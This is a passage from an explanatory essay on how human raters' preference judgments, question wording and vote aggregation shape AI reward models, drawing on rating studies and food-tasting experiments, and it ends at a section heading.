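Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the counts don't show how common each type is among raters' answers in general. The researchers also classified cases partly by subject, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why every greeting ended up as a non-attitude. The examples still show that raters will answer when a form requires it, even when they have no real preference.

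In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The researchers split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then simulated panels of five and took the majority view on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

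The 18.6% figure may combine two separate counts. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 reversed labels when the panels came only from the consistent half of the annotators and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The total, 28, is 18.6% of a set of about 150 requests. If they calculated the percentage this way, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed only about 11% of the labels.

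The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. The researchers compared how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who rates everything that mentions child abuse as very harmful will look consistent, while someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from an abuser's will look less so. This might help explain why the consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who filtered raters this way could lose some of the most discerning ones, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

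They also ran a small survey in which people rated pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### Defending a choice the rater did not make

Raters may not have firm preferences even just after they choose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) borrowed a method from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better response in 20 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response alone and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these pages showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

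Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One of them, comparing answers about why Lucifer is known as the morning star, chose the response that connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Probably fewer than 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that she had not chosen this response, and someone who suspected a misclick or a website fault might have said nothing. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The responses were also short, and participants could no longer see both of them.

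The experiment casts doubt on raters' explanations, because people wrote plausible reasons for choices they had not made. It doesn't show that the original votes were wrong, and participants answered only an overall question. Asking raters what they understood by "helpful" is therefore a weaker check on meaning, since they may make up an account on the spot. Their choices are better evidence, so a developer could show them a few dozen sets like the three replies to the woman who lost her job, and see whether some raters regularly pick consolation and others regularly pick the list of tasks.

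Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. A question that names the quality being tested does part of this for them, and might give them a reason they remember on the next page. The experiment didn't include such a question, so this is a guess.

### The warm lecturer and the confident answer

Even if all the raters agree on what a quality means, they may be unable to judge it separately because of the halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking trait influences the judgment of other traits.

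Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a filmed interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with an accent. Half saw him being warm and respectful towards his students, and the rest saw him being cold and distrustful. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was about evenly divided on his accent, but the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it.

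He may have smiled more when he was being warm, so the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The silent films could not show whether his accent had changed, so the accent result is less certain than the other two.

Most students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If raters are no better at noticing this influence, asking them whether tone affected their judgment of safety won't reveal much.

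But it isn't obviously a mistake to find an accent more appealing because you like the speaker. A halo effect would be more worrying in judgments of factual error, because whether a response contains an error doesn't depend on the reader's feelings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found signs of this effect in two experiments.

In the first, crowd workers checked AI responses for ten kinds of error. To test attention, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the model had written for a different request. Such a response is irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions explained that correct information should pass the factual check even if it was off topic. Workers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. They did not report more repetition or bad formatting, so they could judge those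 two qualities, which a reader can check at a glance, separately from relevance.

For the second experiment, the researchers told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the crowd workers. The researchers also checked a subset of the responses themselves. These are the shares in which each group found a factual error:

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
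|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd workers found the most errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind and knew what they were testing, so their figures are rough. But the crowd workers reported three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, so tone evidently influenced their judgment of the facts even if the true error rate was the same for every tone.

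This may reflect the workers' conditions more than their ability. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was 60 pence for a pair of responses and typically came to over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read two responses and check both for seven kinds of error. Someone in a hurry would be tempted to take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. A rater with more time and only the facts to check would probably do better, which would favour asking a single named question, but Hosking and colleagues did not test this.

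Asking raters about overall quality doesn't keep tone from affecting their scores either. In the same study, other people scored the responses for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. This may be partly because better responses sound more assertive. In the first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores far more than a factual error did. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers relied on crowd workers to identify the errors and the workers missed most of them, whereas a refusal is hard to miss. Even so, a developer worried that raters will believe a wrong dose because it is stated confidently has no reason to expect the overall question to help.

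### Asking together or apart

If one judgment influences another, an obvious precaution is to collect them separately. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested this with crowd workers, who rated sentences that three computer systems had generated from structured data. The workers judged whether each sentence included all the useful information, whether a native speaker could have written it, and how good it was overall. In one setup a worker rated all three qualities in a single task, while in the other each quality had its own task.

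When workers rated everything together, naturalness and overall quality correlated at between 0.28 and 0.54, depending on the rating scale. When workers rated the two in separate tasks, the correlation was roughly zero on all three scales. Novikova and colleagues conclude that collecting ratings for each criterion separately minimizes the correlation between them. The organizers of a larger competition between such systems, described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), used separate tasks for naturalness and quality for this reason.

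The result is hard to interpret because the researchers changed two things at once. Workers who rated naturalness in a separate task also did not see the data that the sentence was supposed to express, so they could not tell whether anything was missing. Workers who rated informativeness saw the data in both arrangements, and informativeness correlated more strongly with overall quality in separate tasks (0.54 to 0.74) than in a single task (0.00 to 0.55). Hiding the data may therefore have mattered more than separating the tasks.

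A low correlation isn't necessarily a sign of success, either. The researchers defined overall quality to include grammar and fluency, so more natural sentences should have scored somewhat higher on it. A correlation of zero could mean the naturalness ratings were mostly noise. The three systems may have been about equally fluent, since none of the scales ranked them clearly on naturalness.

In another comparison by Hosking and colleagues, the workers who checked for errors also gave each response an overall score. These scores matched the reported errors more closely than did the scores of people who had not checked. The researchers attribute this to priming: looking for particular errors made workers count them more heavily. But a worwho simply disliked a response might also have reported more errors in it and given it a lower score. Having different people check for errors and give overall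 scores would prevent both effects.

The experiment with sentences also suggests hiding from raters whatever a judgment doesn't require. A rater who checks facts in absolute terms could often work without seeing the user's request, so she could not mark a response down for being off topic. This won't work for helpfulness or harmlessness, because both depend on what the user asked.

### An objection with nowhere to go

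Asking each rater about only one quality creates a different problem, which food researchers call dumping. Tasters who notice a quality but have no scale for it tend to express it on whatever scale they do have.

Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, had tasters rate two drinks repeatedly over 90 seconds. One contained only a sweetener, and the other also had an aromatic flavour. Tasters rated the flavoured drink as sweeter, but the difference was smaller when they could also rate flavour. Evidently, tasters who could rate only sweetness were partly using that scale to report the flavour.

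A rater who is asked only about helpfulness can be in the same position. Suppose she reads detailed instructions for picking a lock and thinks they do exactly what the user asked, but worries about burglars. The form has no place to record that worry, so she votes for the refusal as "more helpful". This is different from defining "helpful" in a way that excludes dangerous answers. It is also different from a halo effect, in which her disapproval would make her believe the instructions were unclear.

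A fairly small number of such votes can change the result. Suppose the honest votes on the lock-picking pair match those on the painkiller pair earlier, with 90 of 100 raters calling the instructions more helpful and 80 calling the refusal less harmful. With a trade-off weight of 1, the instructions win by 0.8. If 20 of the 90 use their helpfulness vote to object to the harm, the split on helpfulness becomes 70 to 30. The instructions' lead on helpfulness then falls from 2.2 to about 0.85, and the refusal wins by about 0.5. The developer has counted harm twice, under both harmlessness and helpfulness, and can't detect this from the votes.

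Nobody seems to have measured dumping among people who compare AI responses, and the results for drinks may not carry over. Dumping could be less common with AI responses, because sweetness and aroma are easy to confuse, while most people can tell a useful answer from a dangerous one. It could also be more common. Tasters had no motive to put the aroma on the wrong scale, but a rater who thinks an answer could get somebody hurt may feel strongly that she shouldn't vote for it, and choosing the other response is her only way to object.

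### What definitions, separate raters and an outlet can do

When raters understand a quality differently, the natural remedy is to define it and give examples, and the Peking researchers' categories of harm seem to have helped their raters agree. Definitions seem to do less to reduce halo effects. Hosking and colleagues defined factual errors and described the mistake that their workers later made anyway. They suggest giving several examples and training a knowledgeable group of annotators, which is sensible, but they did not try it.

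Using separate raters for each dimension keeps one answer from influencing the next, but it doesn't remove a halo that comes from the response itself. A rater who is never asked about helpfulness will still see the confident tone of a response that gives the wrong dose. Separate raters also make dumping more likely, because each has only one scale on which to record any objection. The Peking raters ranked the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they could record an objection to a crime plan in the harmlessness ranking.

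A developer can combine the two approaches by giving each rater one named question and an outlet for other concerns, such as a box marked "I object to this response for another reason". The main evidence for this comes from the tasting experiments. Tasters who had used both scales in an earlier session dumped just as much when they later had only one. The box should therefore appear with every pair, since seeing it on some pairs probably won't protect raters on the others. In one of the studies, tasters also rated the plain sweetened drink as less sweet when the flavour scale was present. Clark and Lawless suspect that they split a single sensation across the two scales because both were on the form. A box for objections might similarly lead raters to look for something to object to.

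Giving raters a separate place to record other flaws won't remove a halo effect either. The crowd workers who reported extra factual errors in off-topic responses had a question about relevance on the same form. They recorded the problem there, but it still affected their judgment of the facts.

A developer can use this difference to find out which problem she has. She would ask all her raters which of the two lock-picking responses is more helpful, and give a random half the box for objections. If the response with instructions gets 70% of the votes without the box and 90% with it, some raters had been using their vote to object to the harm. If the share stays at 70%, the box has not helped, and she should look at what raters take "helpful" to mean or whether disapproval is affecting their judgment of helpfulness. She should also include some pairs with nothing objectionable, such as two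 soup recipes, to check that the box doesn't change those votes.

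## Do informed raters agree more, and is that agreement worth having?

Raters who answer an overall question may disagree because they use different criteria, so naming one criterion should bring their answers closer together. Agreement did rise in the most direct comparison, which was run by the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF. But raters can also agree more because they have learned what the researchers prefer, or because they can no longer express a disagreement within the question, so a developer needs to know why agreement rose.

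### The same responses under two kinds of question

Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness in their first round of training. To see what the separation achieved, they then had raters judge the same responses by overall preference. The table shows how often two raters agreed, alongside figures from BeaverTails, the group's larger dataset, which contains only comparisons on a named dimension. The kappas assume 50% chance agreement.

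| Question | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF: safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF: overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| BeaverTails: helpfulness | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails: harmlessness | 60.91% | 0.22 |

In Safe RLHF, naming the dimension raised agreement modestly. If every pair divided raters in the same proportion, the overall agreement figure would correspond to a split of 74 to 26, the safety figure to 79 to 21, and the helpfulness figure to 81 to 19. The majority would therefore have gained about five to seven raters in 100.

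Dai and colleagues don't report how many comparisons these rates are based on, how many raters judged each pair, or whether the same people answered both kinds of question. They also don't correct for chance agreement. If about 800 pairs were judged twice under each question, the smaller gap, 4.9 points, would equal two standard errors. The project probably had more pairs than that, so sampling error is not the main concern.

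A bigger worry is that some of the extra agreement on the named questions may come from the raters' guides rather than from the naming. The researchers wrote guides to the harm categories and to the two rankings, but they describe no guide to weighing helpfulness against harm.

The safety figure may also overstate how often raters' own judgments matched, because the group's procedure required them to rank an answer labelled safe above one labelled unsafe. If 20% of pairs had one answer of each kind and both raters saw the same labels, they would agree on all of those pairs, and a total of 66.53% would imply only 58% agreement on the rest. The labels may have influenced the overall votes too, but raters were not required to follow them there.

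The BeaverTails figures show why no single percentage should be given too much weight. Ji and colleagues asked the same two named questions as Dai and colleagues, with much the same guides, and got agreement about six points lower. That gap is as large as the one between named and overall questions within Safe RLHF. The comparison within Safe RLHF is still the better evidence, because raters saw the same responses under both questions. But the choice of response pairs evidently matters as much as the question, and raters will disagree about two answers of about equal quality whatever the developer asks.

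The BeaverTails raters agreed far more often when they labelled single exchanges as safe or unsafe (81.68% of the time) than when they ranked answers by safety. About 45% of the exchanges were labelled safe, so the kappa is roughly 0.63, almost three times the kappa for the rankings. Many of the rankings compared two safe answers or two unsafe ones, and the 14 harm categories give raters little help in deciding which of two unsafe answers, such as two burglary plans, is worse.

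### Agreement with the research team

Dai and colleagues report a second benefit of named questions. The research team inspected a 10% sample of the work and normally approved at least 90% of the answers, but the average approval rate fell below 80% with the overall question. Ji and colleagues saw a gain of about 15% in quality checks after switching from one way of asking named questions to another, so their result is not evidence against the overall question.

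Both figures measure agreement with the researchers, which raters can increase by learning what the researchers think. During the first two weeks of labelling for BeaverTails, the researchers rejected every batch. For about two months they discussed raters' questions with the labelling company almost daily, and agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90%. Ji and colleagues say the new procedure was a significant factor, but the raters were also learning the researchers' views during this time.

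Approval is also a looser standard than it sounds. If each rater independently gave the researchers' answer 90% of the time, two raters would match each other at least 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but in Safe RLHF they matched 69% of the time on helpfulness. The most likely explanation is that the inspectors looked at each rater's answer and passed it if they found it defensible, so they would have approved opposite answers to a close call. The approval and agreement figures may also come from different stages of the work, before and after raters corrected rejected batches.

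On that reading, the fall in approval under the overall question has two possible causes. Raters may have made more choices that nobody could defend, or the researchers may have had firm views on how much harmlessness should count and marked down raters who weighed it differently. In the second case, the inspection measured whether raters agreed with the researchers about how much harmlessness should count.

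The group's next dataset could have helped settle this, because its raters gave both separate and overall preferences for the same pairs. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary raters agreed with researchers 83.8% of the time, but it doesn't break that figure down by question or report how often raters agreed with each other. The raters also saw labels and analysis suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 model before they decided. GPT-4 then carried out the first inspection, and a batch had to pass on at least 80% of the sampled items. The researchers found that this process made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. It would probably do so even if the suggestions were wrong, since people who read the same advice tend to give the same answer.

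### Where the disagreement could come from

Conflict pairs are the obvious place for an overall question to lose agreement. Take the request about picking locks, and suppose that 60% of raters put safety first, 40% put helpfulness first, and each applies her own criterion correctly 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The share of raters who choose the refusal, the safer response, is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

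Two raters choose the same response with probability 0.56² + 0.44² = 0.51, barely above chance. If the developer asks the same people which response is safer, everyone uses one criterion, and agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the criteria conflict in 30% of the pairs and agreement is 0.68 on the others, the overall question would produce agreement of about 0.63.

This is very close to what Dai and colleagues found, but another explanation fits just as well. Suppose all the raters have the same priorities and simply find the overall question harder, so that they get it right 74% of the time instead of 80%. Agreement then falls to about 0.62, almost the same as under the first explanation. A developer who switches to named questions has stopped recording a disagreement about values if the first explanation is right, but has removed noise if the second is.

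A small change to the example reverses the result. When one response is both safer and more helpful, a rater who considers both qualities has two chances to notice that it is better. If she judges each quality correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors that follow a bell curve, combining the two judgments makes her right about 88% of the time. Agreement on these pairs would be 0.79. With conflict in 30% of pairs as before, the overall question would produce total agreement of about 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a named question.

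Which question produces more agreement should therefore depend on how often the dimensions conflict. Dai and colleagues drew their first-round requests mainly from safety datasets, in which conflict is presumably common. Their result is a reasonable guide to similar material, but it may not hold for a developer whose users mostly ask for things like recipes.

She could also use conflict pairs to distinguish the two explanations. If naming the dimension raises agreement mostly on conflict pairs, the raters probably had different priorities. If it raises agreement equally on every kind of pair, the overall question was probably just harder or vaguer. She would need several raters for each pair under each question, and separate ratings of helpfulness and harm to identify the conflict pairs.

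### The sweetest sample and the odd one out

In one food-testing comparison, naming the quality clearly helps. A taster receives three samples of a drink, two plain and one with a little extra sugar. In a triangle test, the experimenter asks her which sample is the odd one out. In a three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC) test, he asks which is the sweetest. The samples are the same in both tests, and a guess is right a third of the time in each, but tasters do much better when asked for the sweetest.

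The usual model assumes that a sample's apparent sweetness varies from sip to sip, following a bell curve around an average. d′ is the gap between the averages of the sweetened and plain drinks, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 1, the model predicts that a taster will find the sweetest sample 63% of the time but the odd one out only 42%.

The difference comes from how she has to use her impressions. Suppose she perceives the two plain samples as −1.5 and 0.3 on a sweetness scale and the sweetened one as 1.0. If she is looking for the sweetest, she correctly picks the sweetened sample. If she is looking for the odd one out, she wrongly picks the plain sample at −1.5, because 0.3 and 1.0 are closer together. An unusually weak sip of the plain drink can therefore mislead her only when she is looking for the odd one out.

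Better performance also means more agreement. Two tasters working independently would pick the same sample 47% of the time if asked for the sweetest, and 34% if asked for the odd one out, which is barely above chance. The tasters agree more because more of them are right, not because they have learned the experimenter's opinions or suppressed their own. This is the strongest reason to think that naming the dimension can produce agreement worth having.

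The parallel with raters is only partial. The experimenter knows which drink has the extra sugar, so he can check that agreement and accuracy rise together. A developer can do the same when raters judge whether a painkiller dose is correct. But in the lock-picking pair, no fact determines which response is better overall, so two raters who perceive both responses perfectly can still disagree.

A rater asked an overall question is looking for the better response, though she may have to decide for herself what "better" means. She isn't looking for the odd one out, so the 21-point difference between the two tests doesn't show how much naming a quality would help her.

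Asking tasters to pick the sweetest sample works only if the experimenter knows that the samples differ in sweetness. If he has added something bitter instead, the tasters could do little better than guess, though they might still find the odd one out if asked to look for it. Similarly, a developer who asks raters only which response is more harmless could get little better than guesses when the real difference is that one response contains an invented fact.

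### Getting agreement through instructions

A developer can also raise agreement without naming a single dimension. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well AI systems judge answers to questions about images. For part of it, three experts each decided whether each of two responses was correct and then which was better. After some pilot work, the researchers told the experts to concentrate on major errors, count serious omissions as errors, and look for mistakes in seeing the image, in reasoning and in knowledge.

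The share of responses on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Unanimity among three people is a harder standard than agreement between two, and agreement between pairs of experts rose from 74% to 83%, a slightly larger rise than Safe RLHF got from naming the dimension. Agreement on which response was better also rose, from 63% to 75%, on a measure that Yasunaga and colleagues call "non-disagreement" but don't define. That was an overall judgment, since the final instructions asked the experts to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and more.

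However, the experts answered it right after judging whether each response was correct, and those judgments may have influenced their answers. The researchers also changed several instructions at once and did not run the old and new versions side by side. Their result is good evidence that careful instructions help, but it doesn't show which change helped.

Some of the new agreement came from asking experts to focus on objective errors and overlook points that Yasunaga and colleagues considered too ambiguous or subjective. In the pilot, for example, some experts had objected when a response described the liquid on a garage floor as water or oil, because the image didn't make clear which it was. Setting such objections aside is sensible for a test of AI judges, because the researchers need reliable answers. But a developer might want to know that her assistant states guesses as facts, and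 experts given these instructions would report it less often.

The guidelines for *PKU-SafeRLHF* go further. When a user asks for a plan and only one response has a bulleted or numbered list, raters should prefer that response, unless accuracy or the amount of information already decides the comparison. Raters who follow this rule will agree, but their agreement is no evidence that users like lists. The guidelines also class some comparisons as "unmarkable", including choices between two pieces of creative writing that depend only on personal preference. Leaving out such pairs raises the measured agreement rate, as it does in Omni-Reward.

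In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the researchers' written standard, and the researchers treat disagreement as a sign of a problem. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the researchers want to record disagreement. In an experiment on hate speech, raters with detailed guidelines agreed much more than raters who gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide in advance which kind of data they want.

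A question that names the dimension can produce either prescriptive or descriptive data. "Which response is less harmful, according to these 14 categories?" is prescriptive, while "Which response seems less harmful to you?" is descriptive. An overall question also becomes prescriptive with enough rules attached. High agreement is a sign of success for prescriptive data, but for descriptive data it is only a finding about the raters. A developer who rejects batches with less than 90% agreement is no longer collecting descriptive data, even if they ask raters for their opinions.

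### What people disagree about

How much agreement a named question could add depends on why raters disagree in the first place. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three annotators judge 160 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and explain their answers. The annotators knew that "better" meant more helpful and harmless, but the researchers deliberately gave them no strict definitions. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers then sorted the cases of low agreement by cause:

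| Cause | Share of low-agreement cases |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% |
| Different criteria | 29% |
| A request whose answer depends on personal taste | 28% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% |
| A plain mistake | 2% |

Naming the dimension in the question would mainly help with the cases in the second row, but it wouldn't remove all of them. In a common example, one response answered the user directly and the other asked clarifying questions. Annotators differed over which style they preferred, and each could have called their favourite "more helpful". Naming a dimension would do even less to resolve differences in taste. If someone asks what to do on holiday, and one response suggests shopping and the other a zoo, raters asked which is more helpful will divide much as they would if asked which is better.

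Definitions and examples might help annotators agree on how good a response must be before they prefer it. In one case, neither response gave good tips for cooling down, but some annotators liked the wording of one. Many such disagreements were between an annotator who preferred one response and another who thought both were bad. If the form had offered only two choices, the second annotator would have had to pick more or less at random, and the two would sometimes have agreed by luck.

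These percentages are rough, because Yeh and colleagues assigned the causes themselves from the annotators' notes and report only shares, not the number of cases. But the small share of plain mistakes is striking, since developers often treat disagreement as a sign of error. Mistakes were more common where all eight independently trained reward models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label. The researchers attributed 64% of those cases to mislabelling. So a developer who discards comparisons because raters disagree may mostly be removing differences of judgment, while keeping errors that a second look would have caught.

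### What agreement is worth

More agreement is worth having on questions of fact. If 95 of 100 raters with a dosing guide agree that a painkiller dose is too high, and only 70 might have noticed without it, the developer is better off providing the guide. The extra agreement here comes from raters making fewer mistakes, as it does in the test for sweetness.

A reward model may learn less from comparisons that everyone finds easy, though. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used judgments of short summaries of online posts. The 22 people who judged them all chose the same summary in one pair and split 11 to 11 on another. The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, using a different set for each model: the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture, and a random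 sample.

The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. This suggests that a developer should avoid very low agreement but has little reason to maximize it. But the new comparisons were a random sample, so their spread of agreement resembled the mixture's, which may have given that model an advantage.

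Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of a separate set of news summaries. The model trained on high-agreement comparisons matched the experts' ratings of factual consistency more closely than the model trained on the mixture (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.35). The model trained on the mixture did better on coherence (0.54 compared with 0.35) and on whether a summary had picked out the important content (0.74 compared with 0.51). If this holds more generally, selecting for agreement would favour qualities that are easy to check over those that take more judgment.

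They did not vary the question, so they can't show what happens when agreement rises because the developer has named a dimension. Their experiment is more relevant to a developer who filters her data by agreement, or who chooses her question mainly because it produces high agreement. Anthropic's researchers found a related problem in their own data, where a rater's agreement with them was a poor indicator of the quality of the conversations she produced.

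Raters may also agree only because they are alike. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the 70 BeaverTails raters had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the preferences in the data. All of them had at least a college-level education and had passed the researchers' entrance test. Such a group could agree closely about a gun control answer that would divide a wider public. Naming the value dimension doesn't make raters alike, but it can make their similarity harder to notice, because an agreed answer to "Which is less harmful?" looks like a measurement rather than an opinion.

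The most serious objection is that a named question can leave a disagreement about values unrecorded. Suppose 100 raters split 55 to 45 in favour of the lock-picking instructions over the refusal. When they are asked the two named questions, 90 call the instructions more helpful and 80 call the refusal less harmful, as in the earlier example. Agreement is now high on both questions, but nobody has changed their mind about what the assistant should do. If the developer keeps only these answers, she won't know that her raters were almost evenly divided on the decision she has to make.

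A defender of named questions could fairly reply that the 55 to 45 split reflected slips, guesses and different readings of "better" as well as values. A developer can find out how much of the split was noise by asking the same raters the overall question again a week later. If about half of them change their votes, the split was mostly noise and she loses little by dropping the question. If 90 of them vote the same way, they hold stable views, and she should find out whether they disagree about burglars and forgetful householders or only about what "better" means.

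A developer who relies on named questions could also ask separate raters the overall question for a few hundred conflict pairs. She would then have the more consistent labels for training and still know where people disagree about what the assistant should do.

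## What the reward model learns from each kind of question

A reward model learns from votes without the reasons behind them. Suppose half of the votes answer "Which response is more helpful?", the other half answer "Which is less harmful?", and the developer pools them for training without recording which is which. The model then fits a single score to both kinds of vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how that score will rank the responses.

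They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the training data. When a question names a criterion, that criterion becomes hidden context if the developer drops the label. With an overall question, each rater's chosen criterion is hidden from the start. Their result therefore applies to both kinds of question.

### Adding up the wins

The score ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against each of the other responses.

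In Bradley-Terry training, the total penalty is lowest when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For these sums to match, a response that won more in total than another needs a higher score. The order of the scores therefore doesn't depend on which responses each one beat, or by which criterion.

The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often, that votes are unlimited, and that the model can give any response any score. (It also requires the best scores to be finite, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.) Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly. For example, a reward model has to score responses to requests it has never seen, so votes on one request affect the scores on another. The theorem is therefore best read as describing where pooled votes push the scores.

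A response can have the highest Borda count and still lose a head-to-head vote. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, while B gets 90% against C. A's vote shares add up to 1.2 and B's to 1.3 (0.4 plus 0.9), so the model gives B the higher score, although most people who compared the two chose A.

### A full answer, a partial answer and a refusal

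Suppose the training data contain three responses to the request about picking locks. The full answer, F, gives instructions that a burglar could follow. The partial answer, S, suggests a few safe things to try on one's own door and explains how to find a locksmith. The refusal, R, gives no help. Raters asked about helpfulness always rank them F, S, R, and raters asked about harmlessness always rank them R, S, F. A share q of the pooled votes comes from raters asked about helpfulness.

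| Response | Wins on helpfulness (share q) | Wins on harmlessness (share 1 − q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, full answer | Beats S and R | None | 2q |
| S, partial answer | Beats R | Beats F | 1 |
| R, refusal | None | Beats S and F | 2(1 − q) |

If q is 0.7, the totals are 1.4, 1 and 0.6, and the model learns scores of about 0.58 for F, 0 for S and −0.58 for R. With these scores, it predicts that F beats S in 64% of votes and R in 76%. F actually wins 70% of votes against each, so the predicted and actual rates both add up to 1.4.

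F ranks first when q is above one half, R ranks first when q is below one half, and all three tie at exactly one half. S never ranks first alone, though it may be the answer most people want from an assistant. The winner depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to buy.

However, adding a response that is worse than S can change which response wins. Suppose the data also contain a second partial answer, T, which is slightly less helpful and slightly less safe than S. S beats T under both criteria, so its total rises to 2, against 3q for F and 3(1 − q) for R. S now comes first whenever q is between one third and two thirds. Developers often have more than three responses to a request; Dai and colleagues, for instance, collected between three and six.

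S can also win if raters are less sure about close calls. Suppose q is one half, and S is nearly as helpful as F and nearly as safe as R. On helpfulness, 60% of votes favour F over S, but 90% favour S over R. On harmlessness, 60% favour R over S, but 90% favour S over F. S then wins 65% of the votes against each of the others, so its vote shares add up to 1.3, compared with 0.85 each for F and R. The uncertainty helps S because the vote shares then reflect how large each difference is.

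The definition of harmlessness also matters. The Peking University guidelines put legal advice above a bare refusal, so under them the harmlessness order could be S, R, F. S's total then becomes 2 − q, and S leads until q reaches two thirds. Rewriting the harmlessness question in this way may help the partial answer more than keeping better records.

### What labels and overall votes can recover

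If the developer keeps the labels, she has two lists instead of one. In the original example, F has 2 wins on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, S has 1 on each, and R has 0 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. She can use a rule such as "choose the most helpful response that is safe enough", which picks S whatever the value of q.

If she adds the lists with a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the totals are 2w, 1 and 2(1 − w), the same as if she had pooled the votes with q equal to w. She has the advantage of choosing w after seeing the data, but no value of w puts S alone in first place. A weighted sum can put S first only if the scores reflect the size of the differences, as they do when raters are unsure about close calls.

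Overall votes can also put S first, because some raters will judge it the best compromise between the two qualities. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 50 care only about helpfulness and 30 only about harmlessness. The other 20 rank S first and split evenly over whether F or R comes second. S then ties with F at 50 votes each and beats R by 70 to 30. Adding up each response's vote shares gives 1.2 for S, 1.1 for F and 0.7 for R.

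That advantage depends on individual raters weighing both qualities. If 70 raters care only about helpfulness and 30 only about harmlessness, their overall votes are identical to pooled votes with a q of 0.7, and F wins. Asking the overall question then has no advantage over naming the dimension and discarding the label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that under Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who wants F to win and sees S as its main rival can vote for the refusal over S even though she thinks S is better. Raters who know their answers train an AI might have a reason to do this, but an ordinary rater is unlikely to know enough about the other votes to plan it.

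Neither kind of question reliably captures how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it. A minority of students badly need the information, but their votes count no more than those of students who find it mildly boring.

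They prove the general point with two cases. Option A is always worth 0. In the first case, B is worth 3 half of the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 1. In the second case, B is worth 1 or −3 equally often, for an average of −1. The votes split evenly in both cases, so no method that learns only from votes can tell them apart. Labels wouldn't solve this, because if B's gains are in helpfulness and its losses are in safety, B wins every vote on helpfulness and loses every vote on safety in both cases.

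### Training with the criterion hidden

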